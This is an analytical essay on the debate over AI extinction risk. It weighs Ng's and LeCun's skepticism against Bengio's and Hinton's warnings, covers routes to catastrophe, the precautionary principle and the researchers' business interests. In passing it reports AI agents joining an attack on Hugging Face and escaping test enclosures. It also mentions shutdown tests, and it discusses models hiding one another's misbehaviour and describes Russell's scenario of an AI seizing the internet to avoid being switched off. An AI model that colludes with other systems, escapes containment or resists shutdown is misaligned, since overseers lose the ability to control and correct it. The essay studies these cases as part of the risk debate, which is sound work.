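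Both sides in chess also start with equal pieces. A strong amateur would usually beat a grandmaster who played without a queen. In a conflict with AI, people would start with control of the power stations, factories and weapons, which might be a bigger advantage than a queen. But the rules of chess are fixed, whereas an AI could use means that nobody had thought to forbid. It could also start from a strong position if companies and armies had already given it one.

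The comparison also assumes that the opponent wants to win, as a chess player does. Whether AI would have goals that conflict with ours is one of the main things the four researchers disagree about, and the comparison gives no reason to think a system would go rogue. At best, it answers Ng's second and third steps, where he doubts that a rogue system could escape notice and gain the means to kill everyone.

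How much Ng should conclude from failing to find a route to extinction depends on how likely he would be to miss one that exists. If no route exists, he will find none, so if he would miss a real one only 10% of the time, the odds that one exists should fall to a tenth of what they were. If he would miss it 90% of the time, the odds should hardly change. People are probably quite good at foreseeing what a slightly better chatbot could do, and much worse at foreseeing what a superintelligence could do. Ng's search is therefore better evidence about the near future than about the century his estimate covers.

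### Three routes

People have described some routes in more detail than Ng's "it could happen" suggests. Some people mentioned the first to him in 2023. Jan Kulveit and his colleagues described the second in 2025, and Bengio has written about versions of the third.

| Route | What would have to be true | Ng's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Someone wants to kill on a vast scale, AI supplies the abilities they lack, and defenses fail | AI helps with only some of the steps, and the laboratory work remains very difficult |
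| Gradual loss of control over institutions | AI replaces the people that governments and companies depend on, competition punishes those who hold back, and nobody can reverse it later | He found the related idea of AI causing extinction inadvertently too vague to assess |
| Takeover by self-improving AI | AI rapidly makes itself much more capable, its goals conflict with ours, and nothing can stop it | Each of the three steps in his Senate calculation is very unlikely |

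Ng considers deliberate misuse the main risk that deserves more study. He argues from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, that if AI did a tenth of an attacker's work instantly, the other 90% would remain. He said that most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to think a bioweapon would be hard to make even with AI. But if an attacker lacks one essential skill, help with that step could turn certain failure into possible success, however little of the total effort it takes. Even a successful attack would probably leave survivors, so a bioweapon could more easily cause an enormous catastrophe than extinction.

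The gradual route doesn't need a rogue system, so Ng's three-step calculation doesn't apply to it. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that institutions look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and might stop doing so once AI could fill those roles. The most likely result is a permanent loss of control rather than extinction. Ng accepts that AI could concentrate power, but he has questioned whether it will replace people so widely. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, he said that people know far more about their own circumstances and businesses than AI does, and that he saw no plausible way for AI to catch up "for many decades" (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*).

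Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Ng and Bengio agreed on a Davos panel that AI could surpass human intelligence, though not on how far or how soon. Ng's objection to the takeover scenario depends heavily on other AI systems noticing a rogue one and stopping it. More than half of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They all belonged to one company, so the attack doesn't show that rival systems would do the same, but it makes help from other AI look less dependable than Ng assumes in his 1% figure.

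### What would change his mind

Ng repeated his conclusion on Bloomberg TV on 17 September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to NDTV, he said he was "quite dismayed" by the new wave of warnings, which he attributed partly to a desire for publicity, and called fears of extinction "much more science fiction than science." He accepted that AI created cybersecurity risks, and Asianet Newsable reports that he wanted the industry to focus on better testing and safeguards. In New Delhi in October, he dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, saying "technology just doesn't work that way," according to NDTV Profit.

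In 2023 Ng wrote that if AI turned out to reveal classified or otherwise hard-to-get knowledge about bioweapons, there would be a case for keeping that material out of its training data. He also expected early warning of the danger, because well-funded drug companies would be able to create numerous cures quickly and cheaply before a terrorist could use AI to make a weapon. The companies do have more money and skill, but a cure, unlike a weapon, has to be safe as well as effective, so the warning might come late or not at all.

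Ng's Senate statement contains no such sign for a takeover, though its three steps suggest what to look for. In a test like the one he gave GPT-4, a leading model might choose mass killing as a means to an innocent goal. Models from competing companies might hide one another's misbehavior. In a realistic exercise, a model might get past the safeguards on a weapon that could kill billions. Any of these results should raise his estimate of the corresponding step's probability well above 1%.

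But Ng could also call each of these three results an engineering problem, as he did with the attack on Hugging Face. That was a reasonable description of an attack that people contained and could learn from. If he would say the same about all three, though, it is hard to see what evidence short of a catastrophe could change his mind. He could make his view easier to test by naming in advance a result that would change it.

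## Who has to prove what, and when precaution is reasonable

Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would destroy humanity, so people have to decide what to assume in the meantime. Ng wants people who predict extinction to show how it could happen, and says he can't be expected to prove that it won't. Bengio, by contrast, writes in his 2024 essay that the basic case for danger is compelling and the stakes are high, so people should have "very strong evidence" before they conclude there is nothing to worry about.

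It is hard, and may be impossible, to prove that a superintelligence would be safe, or that it would be deadly, before anyone has built one. Whichever side has the burden of proof will therefore probably lose the argument, even if both sides agree about everything AI has done so far.

### Fermi and Szilard

Bengio compares the disagreement to one in 1939 between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. They were considering whether a splitting uranium nucleus would release enough neutrons to split others, which might make possible a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Bengio quotes Szilard's recollection that both wanted to do "the conservative thing." Fermi, who put the chance at about 10%, thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. By Szilard's account, their colleague Isidor Rabi told Fermi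 that 10% was not a remote possibility if people might die of it.

Bengio credits Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, with the point that caution means different things in science and in decision-making. A cautious scientist waits for good evidence before announcing a chain reaction, while a cautious government prepares before the evidence is complete. The two are compatible, since people insure their houses without claiming there will be a fire.

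The example favors Bengio's side because Fermi himself went on to produce a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Most things with a 10% chance of happening never happen, and few people retell those stories. Szilard's precautions also had results he didn't want. He helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American bomb program, and by 1945 Szilard was petitioning against the bomb's use on Japan.

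### The Munk Debate

Bengio and LeCun debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before an audience in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Bengio spoke for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. LeCun spoke against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, 67% of the audience supported the motion beforehand and 33% opposed it. The voting system failed at the end, so the moderator provisionally called the debate a draw and promised to email ballots to all ticket buyers. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of 3 points to LeCun and Mitchell, which implies a final vote of about 64 to 36. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI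 R&D* reports a swing of 4 points.

In a notice, the organizers (Munk Debates, 2023) described this as only 3% of the audience changing their opinions, but more people may have switched, because the swing is a net figure. If 9% of each side had switched, the majority would have lost about 6 points and gained about 3, producing the same 3-point swing. The people who answered the email may also have differed from the audience in the hall, so the vote is weak evidence of who argued better.

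In *Munk AI debate* (2023), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who agrees with Bengio and Tegmark, complains that all four speakers spent much of the debate on how soon dangerous AI would arrive and what governments should do, rather than on the motion, which didn't mention a date. He writes that if astronomers expected a meteor to hit Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat.

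Byrnes also noticed that LeCun denied there was a threat because engineers would deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that someone would deal with it. He compared this to fires in a city. An outsider can say that fires aren't a big problem because they rarely spread, but the fire chief has to think about them constantly. On this point, the two sides could have agreed on what was likely to happen and still voted differently.

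In an interview before the debate, LeCun told The Hub that if people found they couldn't make advanced AI safe, they wouldn't build it. His example was Project Orion, an American plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, which he said people had abandoned because it was too dangerous. But Orion ended partly because a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in space, and a ban like that is closer to what Bengio wants for AI than relying on engineers to be careful.

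In the same interview, LeCun conceded that systems like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if scaled up to human level. He wasn't worried, because he thought scaling would fail, and he bet that such models would disappear within five years. That period ends in mid-2028, but leading systems in 2026 are still built around language models. Under Bengio's rule, companies that keep scaling these models would need strong evidence that LeCun's forecast is correct.

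Tegmark told The Hub that AI companies should be treated like drug companies, which have to persuade a regulator that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. Mitchell argued in the debate that no scientific evidence showed an existential threat. According to Video Highlight's summary, she compared restricting AI because of ungrounded speculation to restricting vaccines because of it. Her comparison is a good warning about the harm false alarms can do. But people can dismiss speculation about vaccines in large part because vaccine makers have to run trials before they get approval, and nobody has run a comparable trial of a superintelligence.

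The speakers also argued about a comparison to Bertrand Russell's teapot. Russell, a philosopher, wrote in 1952 that if he claimed a china teapot too small for any telescope to see was orbiting the sun, nobody could prove him wrong. He thought this gave nobody a reason to believe him. The speaker who answered the comparison is unnamed in Video Highlight but was probably Bengio. He replied that there is no evidence for the teapot, while there is clear evidence that machines are becoming more intelligent.

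This is a fair answer to someone who thinks human-level AI is a fantasy, but LeCun doesn't think that. He doubts that such a machine would have dangerous goals or escape control, and in June 2023 there was little evidence about either. There is more evidence now, including the shutdown tests and the attack on Hugging Face, though it comes from systems much weaker than the ones Bengio fears.

Byrnes instead compares the situation to astronomers seeing a fleet of alien spaceships approaching Earth. Nobody would have a tested mathematical model of what the aliens would do, but it would be absurd to call the danger negligible. These aliens are already in sight, unlike the hostile ones in Ng's comparison, and the two sides disagree about whether progress in AI is comparable evidence of approaching danger.

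Bengio distinguishes between "unlikely" and "uncertain" in his FAQ. He thinks that when a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, people should work on the details rather than dismiss it. That is a reasonable answer to Ng's complaint that the routes to extinction are vague, as long as Ng accepts that they are plausible.

The motion also left open how large a risk has to be before it counts as a threat. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 1% could vote on opposite sides without disagreeing about AI. Whether a 1% risk justifies action depends on what people would have to give up to reduce it.

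### When a precaution is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability of extinction if people take no precaution, and $L$ the loss if it happens. A precaution costs $C$ and removes a fraction $f$ of the risk. On average it is worth taking if

$$p \times f \times L > C, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{C}{f \times L}$$

Suppose the precaution costs 0.1% of what extinction would cost and removes a tenth of the risk. (Both numbers are invented.) The threshold is then $0.001 / 0.1$, or 1%. The invented researchers A and B, who ended up at about 10% and 0.06% after seeing the same chatbots, should make opposite decisions:

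| | Probability of extinction | Expected benefit, as a share of the loss | Cost, as a share of the loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | Take the precaution, which is worth 10 times its cost |
| B | 0.06% | 0.006% | 0.1% | Reject it, because it costs 17 times what it is worth |

A and B care equally about human survival and use the same rule. If A calls B reckless, or B calls A hysterical, they are mistaking a disagreement about probability for one about values.

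The precaution in this example does 0.1% as much harm as the loss itself, which is as bad as 8 million deaths even if the loss counts only the 8 billion people now alive. B should still accept a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk if it does less than 0.006% as much harm as the loss, the equivalent of 480,000 deaths. Much of safety research would pass that test if it worked even moderately well. Ng's position is consistent with this, since he opposed a pause but asked the Senate to fund agencies that would study realistic dangers.

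The fraction $f$ is about as hard to estimate as $p$. In his FAQ, Bengio suggests that cutting the number of people with access to dangerous AI by a factor of a thousand would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. That might be true of misuse, if each user adds about the same danger. Restricting access would help much less if the danger came from a single laboratory losing control of its system. A precaution can even increase the risk, for example if careful developers pause and careless ones overtake them.

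### Pascal's wager and unlimited losses

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that Earth could support at least $10^{16}$ future lives. If each of them counts as much as a life today, the threshold for the same precaution falls to

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{6}}{0.1 \times 10^{16}} = 8 \times 10^{-9}$$

or one in 125 million. Even Ng's estimate of one in 10 million is more than 10 times that. He would have to accept a precaution as bad as 8 million deaths against a danger he considers almost impossible, unless he gave future people less weight. But nobody can reliably tell a risk of one in 10 million from one in a billion, so the decision would depend on a difference that no one can measure.

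If the loss is infinite, its probability stops mattering. A precaution would be worth any finite sacrifice if it had the slightest chance of helping, but infinitely bad if it had the slightest chance of making extinction more likely. A pause might do either, so the rule gives infinitely strong reasons both for and against it.

Critics compare the worry about AI to Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that people should live as if God exists because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. In his 2024 essay, Bengio replies that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. He cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of harm on the scale of extinction. He adds that the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on an infinite loss, because many finite disasters would be unacceptable.

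Bengio's reply shows that he isn't reasoning like Pascal. If the probability of extinction is 5%, the hypothetical precaution would be worth five times its cost even if future generations counted for nothing. But the reply won't persuade Ng, who thinks the probability is tiny and, given that belief, could still fairly compare a request for an expensive precaution to Pascal's wager. The comparison is fair only if extinction is very unlikely, so it can't settle how likely extinction is.

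### The precautionary principle

Bengio says that rational decision-making under this much uncertainty leads to the precautionary principle. That name covers several rules, which ask for very different things:

| Source | What it asks for | What it might mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures | Governments may act before anyone has proved the danger |
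| Wingspread Statement (1998) | The people who want to carry out a risky activity have the burden of proof | Companies must show that a system is safe |
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Activities should not go ahead where people don't fully understand their possible harms | Companies stop building more capable systems |

The skeptics could accept the Rio version, because "cost-effective" allows the calculation that A and B made. Tegmark's comparison with medicines follows the Wingspread version. Bengio comes close to the strictest version when he imagines a world in which all countries cooperate perfectly, so people could avoid any experiment with a "non-trivial risk" of creating uncontrolled human-level AI. How strict that rule would be depends on what counts as non-trivial.

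The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strict versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves. A regulator who must refuse anything that might do serious harm could neither approve a new drug, because it might kill patients, nor ban it, because patients might die without it. Nobody can prove that a pause in AI is harmless either, since it might delay a vaccine needed in the next pandemic, so a strict enough principle would forbid the pause too. This problem has arisen in practice, as when Szilard's letter, a precaution against a German atomic bomb, helped lead to an American one.

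The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered in 2006 by limiting when the precautionary principle applies. Building on John Rawls, he argued that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they have no reliable probabilities, some possible outcomes are unacceptable, and they would lose little by giving up the possible gains. They should also consider only realistic outcomes, so that no one can block a decision by inventing a disaster.

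This version avoids Sunstein's contradiction but doesn't settle the argument about AI. All four researchers would agree that extinction is unacceptable, and Hinton admits that nobody has reliable probabilities. The skeptics deny that extinction is realistic, and they think people would lose a great deal by giving up AI's benefits.

### What caution would cost

Mitchell told The Hub that talking about extinction from AI might even "wipe out some of its potential benefits for humanity." Those benefits could include saving lives. Suppose that advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, and that caution delays it by one year. (The tenth and the delay are invented.) The delay would then lead to 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented, equal to 0.075% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered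 the probability of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. A would accept the delay even if it removed only a hundredth of the risk, while B would have to reject it even if it removed all of the risk, because B's estimate was only 0.06%.

Bengio would rather find a cure for cancer a bit later than risk everyone dying or losing their freedom to get it sooner. He writes that even medical advances that doubled life expectancy wouldn't be worth much if they came with that risk. Given his estimate of the risk, accepting the delay is sensible.

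The skeptics also fear that caution would leave a few companies or governments in control of AI. LeCun argued in the debate that future AI should be open, with many people contributing and checking knowledge as they do for Wikipedia. If governments restricted powerful models to a few approved developers, most researchers couldn't inspect or improve them. In his FAQ, Bengio considers the objection that authoritarian governments could use the fear of extinction to justify monitoring every keyboard.

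Bengio takes these drawbacks seriously. In 2024 he thought that openly released models might still be doing more good than harm, partly because academics need them for safety research, and he called the question of whether to share knowledge freely painful. He wants to restrict access to systems only if they are superhuman and nobody has shown them to be safe. He would put the most powerful ones under neutral international organizations and speed up specialized AI, such as systems for science, which he considers much safer. In his FAQ, he points out that democracies already regulate weapons and monitor large money transfers without becoming police states.

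But software is much easier to copy and hide than weapons, as Bengio admits. He has discussed advanced chips that would run only code approved by an authority all sides had agreed on. Such chips might make a treaty enforceable without anyone monitoring what people do on their computers. They would also give that authority enormous power over AI, which is close to what LeCun wants to prevent.

Bengio has another argument for restricting the release of dangerous models. Developers can't repair a flaw in a model that people have already downloaded, while governments can lift a restriction if the danger turns out to be imaginary. This is a good reason to wait when the stakes are high and more evidence is coming, as long as the restrictions are temporary. But companies that profit from them would have a reason to keep them in place.

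## Whether employers and business interests shaped the skeptics' views

LeCun and Ng have business reasons to oppose restrictions on AI. In 2023 LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which let anyone download its Llama language models, and Ng ran and invested in companies that build on AI. Some critics suspect that these interests, rather than the evidence, explain why the two men think extinction is so unlikely.

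### The charge and the replies

The critics have mostly focused on LeCun. In October 2023, Max Tegmark told him in a post, reproduced by DailyAI, that the arguments for existential risk couldn't be refuted "with snark and corporate lobbying alone." In 2024, LeCun told The Wall Street Journal that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." PC Gamer, in the headline of *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?*, called this the attitude to expect "from any company with so much skin in the AI game." 80 Level, a site for game developers, pointed to his "vested financial interest in the advancement of AI."

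Zuckerberg has said that Meta's business doesn't rely on selling access to AI models (Fortune, 2025), so Meta could give its models away at less cost than OpenAI could. A law restricting downloadable models because of extinction risk would have directly hurt that strategy.

LeCun defends open models on political grounds. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called the concentration of power in proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He also seems to have influenced Meta's policy. According to a press account reposted by Climateer Invest (2026), when Zuckerberg asked him to lead the development of Llama, he agreed on condition that the models would be open and free. His opinions may therefore match Meta's interests partly because Meta followed his advice.

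Critics have said less about Ng, although his stake is at least as direct. Besides DeepLearning.AI, he founded AI Fund, which starts and finances AI companies, and in April 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, which sells computing power to AI developers. In remarks reported by Global Venturing, a publication for corporate investors, he complained that other companies' hype had caused fear and over-regulation. Both are bad for start-ups like those he finances. He has responded to talk of motives mainly by pointing out the motives of the companies that warn about extinction.

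### Three versions of the claim

A business interest can affect what people say without affecting what they believe. It can also affect their beliefs without their noticing, or determine which people a company hires. Each of these accusations needs different evidence.

| Version | What it claims about a skeptic | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misstatement | He thinks the risk is serious but denies it in public | Private messages or colleagues' accounts that contradict his public statements |
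| Motivated reasoning | He sincerely thinks the risk is tiny, partly because that suits him | His opinion changes when his interests do, or he demands better evidence of danger than of safety |
| Selection | He already held the opinion, and companies prefer to hire people who do | The opinion is older than the job, and worried people don't get hired or don't stay |

Motivated reasoning is common enough to need no special explanation. In 1993 the economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues reported an experiment in which students read documents from a real lawsuit over a road accident. They assigned some students to act for the injured man and others for the defendant, and paid them extra for accurately predicting what a judge would award. Those acting for the injured man predicted about $14,500 more on average, although everyone had read the same documents. In a further experiment, reported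 in 1995, the gap was much smaller when students learned their side only after reading the documents.

LeCun and Ng had been on a side for years when they first used ChatGPT. So had Hinton, though, because he worked for Google.

### LeCun at Meta and after

There is no good evidence that LeCun has been lying about his views. No leaked message or account from a former colleague shows that he is privately worried, and he has said things that were awkward for his employer. In 2023 he called systems like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" while Meta was building similar ones. In the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg announced a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight." Quartz noted at the time that LeCun had spent years arguing that current methods couldn't reach even the intelligence of an animal.

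Even people who have reason to think badly of LeCun don't treat him as a fraud. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton called him "my friend" and described LeCun's view that people will stay in control as an ordinary difference of opinion. Gary Marcus, who has argued with LeCun for years, called him arrogant but credited him with a commitment to science in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, a piece about LeCun's departure.

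Motivated reasoning is harder to rule out. LeCun's well-known remarks about the risk all date from after he joined Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2013, so they don't show what he thought before he had the job. But he rejected Russell's argument in 2019, before Meta had a language model to defend. The company released the first Llama in February 2023.

LeCun's interests have changed twice since then. In July 2025 Zuckerberg said that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. LeCun did not become more cautious along with his employer. *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* (Olson, 2025) reported that by November he was leaving, after 12 years, to start his own company. In October 2026 he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, though his opinion should have weakened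 by then if it had depended on Meta's salary.

But LeCun still had a business interest in the debate after leaving. His company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 and builds world models for industry as an alternative to language models. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* points out that he now competes with the companies he criticizes. One of these competitors is OpenAI, whose test enclosures he calls "horribly designed."

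The interests of LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, don't all favor playing down the danger. In a 2025 talk in Paris, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said the world needed systems that are "controllable and safe by design," unlike language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. A company selling such systems would benefit if customers feared language models. Yet in Seoul he defended fine-tuning, which weakens the case for buying his product. The company does share Meta's interest in light regulation and in investors who aren't afraid of AI.

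LeCun believed that language models were a dead end before he founded AMI Labs. While still at Meta, he told an audience at HEC Paris that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, "despite what people with financial interests claim." He founded the company because of this belief, so the company can't be the source of it.

The steadiness of LeCun's opinion is still weak evidence against motivated reasoning. People rarely rethink their beliefs from scratch when they change jobs, and he also has a reputation to protect. He had called the fear of extinction "preposterous" and compared it to an "apocalyptic cult," according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, and it would be embarrassing to change his mind now. His reaction to the attack on Hugging Face is a possible sign of bias. In 2023 he had counted on careful testing, but when OpenAI's testing failed, he blamed the company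 and said he had "zero concerns." However, someone who honestly thought present AI was too weak to matter might have reacted the same way.

### Ng's companies

We can't use Ng's record to choose between the three versions, because he has had some commercial interest in AI for as long as he has publicly discussed the risk. When he compared the risk to overpopulation on Mars in 2015, he was running AI research at Baidu and had already co-founded Google Brain and Coursera. He has since left Baidu, started several companies and joined Amazon's board, and he hasn't become noticeably more worried. Motivated reasoning would also predict this, since each of these positions gave him a reason to want the public to welcome AI.

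His 2015 view can't have come from an interest in free language models, which hardly existed then. That interest could explain why he now talks so much about laws that would restrict them.

Ng's position as an Amazon director is hard to interpret, because Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, whose leaders are among the people he accuses of exaggeration. He calls warnings about extinction ridiculous, but they benefit Amazon's shareholders if, as he says, they help AI companies raise money.

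Ng also did two things in 2023 that don't fit a purely commercial motive. He asked people who disagreed with him to explain what he had missed, and he asked the Senate to fund research into realistic dangers. So he probably wasn't deliberately misstating his views. These actions are weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because he judged his critics' answers himself.

### Hinton and Bengio as comparisons

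The four researchers' views appear to match their business interests, but this could be a coincidence. LeCun and Ng had business interests and weren't worried, while Hinton, who had left Google, and Bengio, a professor, were worried. If two of four people have a business interest and two are skeptics, the skeptics will be the two with an interest one time in six by chance.

The match between researchers' views and their employers' interests also depends on when we look. Hinton became alarmed at the beginning of 2023, while Google was still paying him, and left in May. He is a clear example of someone reaching a conclusion that didn't suit his employer, although the job was part-time and he had planned to retire at about that age.

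His case also shows that a company can influence a public debate without making anyone lie, because its employees can keep quiet. Hinton has admitted that he didn't want to criticize Google publicly until he had quit. Fortune (2023) reports that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that he hadn't spoken out during his decade there, especially after Google forced out her colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020. Mitchell was talking about harms such as discrimination, which she thought he was skipping over to worry about something more distant.

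Hinton's departure is also consistent with selection. If worried researchers leave and unworried ones stay, the people who speak for AI companies will seem less worried than researchers in general, even if no company has changed anyone's mind. Such selection would affect how many people hear LeCun's opinion, but the opinion would still be his own.

Bengio had less to lose financially by warning people. He co-founded the start-up Element AI in 2016, but ServiceNow, a software company, bought it in 2020. He now runs LawZero, whose donors include people and foundations worried about advanced AI. That gives him an interest in the danger being real, but it can't explain why he changed his mind, because he founded LawZero two years later. On open models, he has argued against a professor's usual interest. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*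 that such models are "a lifeline for academic research," including his own.

### The charge against the companies that warn

LeCun and Ng make the reverse accusation, that AI companies profit from fear of extinction. In October 2023 LeCun wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were attempting a "regulatory capture of the AI industry," meaning they wanted rules that would protect established firms like theirs from competitors. Two days later he wrote that at least one big technology company was releasing open models "and not lying about AI existential risk," and added a smiling face. This remark comes close to an accusation that he said that year he had not made.

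Ng made the charge again in New Delhi in October 2026. NDTV Profit reports that he gave three motives:

- Saying that AI could end the world is "great PR" because people talk about it.
- It suggests to investors that the company's technology must be very powerful.
- It helps persuade governments to restrict free models, which are "a huge competitive threat" to a company that has spent billions on its own.

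LeCun disagrees that the warnings are good publicity. He told Forlini that same month that warning people AI could kill them was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine." They could both be right if the warnings impress investors and frighten everybody else. But two critics with similar views disagree about whether the warnings are good for business, so the motive for them isn't obvious.

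The accused companies have denied it. Hassabis said in 2023 that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture and that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has also accused Amodei of wanting to control the industry, which Amodei called an "outrageous lie" in 2025 (Fortune, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words*, 2025). By September 2026 Huang was saying that AI leaders who warned of doom "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026). Huang, who put the chance of doom at 0%, has a business interest of his own, because a slowdown in AI would reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

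Statements from people inside the companies in 2026 suggest that many of the warnings are sincere. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that employees there and at OpenAI "earnestly believe" in the danger. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that staff at leading laboratories had sought counseling or taken time off because they feared what their work might do. They would be unlikely to do so if the warnings were only marketing. LeCun seems to accept at least some of the time that the staff's fears are sincere, since he attributes them to "paranoia." The Decoder reports that, while he was at Meta, he said Amodei warned about AI and kept building it either because he was dishonest or because he was deluded and thought only he was enlightened enough to be trusted with it. In the 2026 interview he called Amodei deluded and crazy but also, according to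 Perfil, "honest."

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, which exempted nearly all small developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments. OpenAI's opposition is evidence against a simple version of the charge, that it warned about extinction in order to get rules like these, but a company might still want national rules that it had helped to write.

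The charge doesn't fit Hinton and Bengio well. Hinton told Ng in 2023 that he had left Google to speak freely, and called that "a data point that does not fit this conspiracy theory." According to Business Insider, LeCun told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research, but didn't accuse them of seeking profit. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983 as "bootleggers and Baptists." Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted it because it brought them customers. The bootleggers' profits are a good reason to read the law carefully, but they don't show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. Bengio has partly accepted LeCun's warning. He told Business Insider that governments should listen to independent voices as well as companies, and he called the concentration of power "the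 number two problem" after existential risk.

### How much weight to give interested testimony

When people can check an argument, they can't refute it by pointing to the motives of the person who made it. LeCun's 2023 claim that errors accumulate in language models fails if the models can correct themselves, whatever his motives. His point that a better enclosure would have stopped OpenAI's agents is probably right, even though it is convenient for him.

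Motives matter more when listeners have to take someone's word for something. Anyone can check Ng's multiplication in his Senate statement, but the estimate that a leading system has less than a 0.1% chance of going rogue is his own judgment. The likelihood ratio shows how much an interest weakens such testimony. Suppose a listener thinks a risk is equally likely to be low or high and then asks an expert. (The percentages in the first two columns are invented.)

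| Expert | Says "low" if the risk is low | Says "low" if the risk is high | Listener's probability of low risk after hearing "low" | Listener's probability of high risk after hearing "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no interest | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Gains if people think the risk is low | 95% | 70% | 58% | 86% |

Reassurance from the expert with a stake raises the listener's confidence from 50% to only 58%, because the expert would probably have offered it anyway. A warning from the same expert is stronger evidence than one from someone with no stake.

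By this reasoning, Hinton's alarm deserved extra weight while he was still at Google, as did LeCun's low opinion of language models while Meta was spending heavily on them. In June 2026 LeCun was still saying that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, but the statement deserves less weight now that he sells an alternative.

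People can make their testimony more credible by giving up their stake in the outcome. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, owned shares in an AI company while he supported SB 1047, and opponents called this a conflict of interest. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave away about $20 million worth of shares. Neither LeCun nor Ng has done anything comparable, but that would be a lot to ask of people whose careers consist of building AI.

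Researchers' interests can also be personal. Bengio, who found it painful to question his own work, wrote in August 2023 that most people want to see themselves as fundamentally good and their work as useful. He urged people with strong positions on both sides, "including myself of course," to look for self-serving bias in themselves. Before 2023, all four researchers had this reason to believe that AI was safe, and Hinton and Bengio changed their minds despite it. Since then, their public roles have depended on the danger being real. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that he now sees his mission as warning people about AI. That would make it harder for him to change his mind again, so the fact that he hasn't is weaker evidence than his original change of mind in 2023.

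## Where other senior AI researchers stand

Hinton and Bengio differ from LeCun and Ng in several beliefs, so comparing only these four can't show which ones explain their disagreement. Other senior researchers hold different combinations of those beliefs. If one of them fears extinction but expects human-level AI to take 80 years, then people can fear extinction without expecting such AI soon. A researcher who expects superhuman AI and isn't alarmed would show that this expectation isn't enough to cause alarm. These cases can rule out a belief as the full explanation, but they can't show how often it matters.

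### Two researchers who worried before ChatGPT

Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible* in 2019, the year he argued with LeCun about the coffee robot. In it he put human-level AI about 80 years away, which he called considerably more conservative than the typical researcher's estimate. He still thought people should start work on safety, as they would if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 50 years. In response to Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars, he wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity there without considering what people would breathe.

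Russell now expects human-level AI much sooner, and Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reports him saying that it is one to four years away. He also described a route to catastrophe in more detail than most of the people Ng consulted did. In his example, an AI system shuts down American air traffic control for weeks, and when people try to switch it off, it might take over the internet to prevent them. People could then stop it only by shutting down the internet, which would wreck supply chains and might kill millions.

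This would be a loss of control rather than extinction, and it requires an AI that acts to preserve itself but no unknown technology. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Russell says AI systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct," a stronger claim than the shutdown tests support. He also speculates that machines might "turn off the sun for a few days," and Ng could fairly object that nobody knows how that would work.

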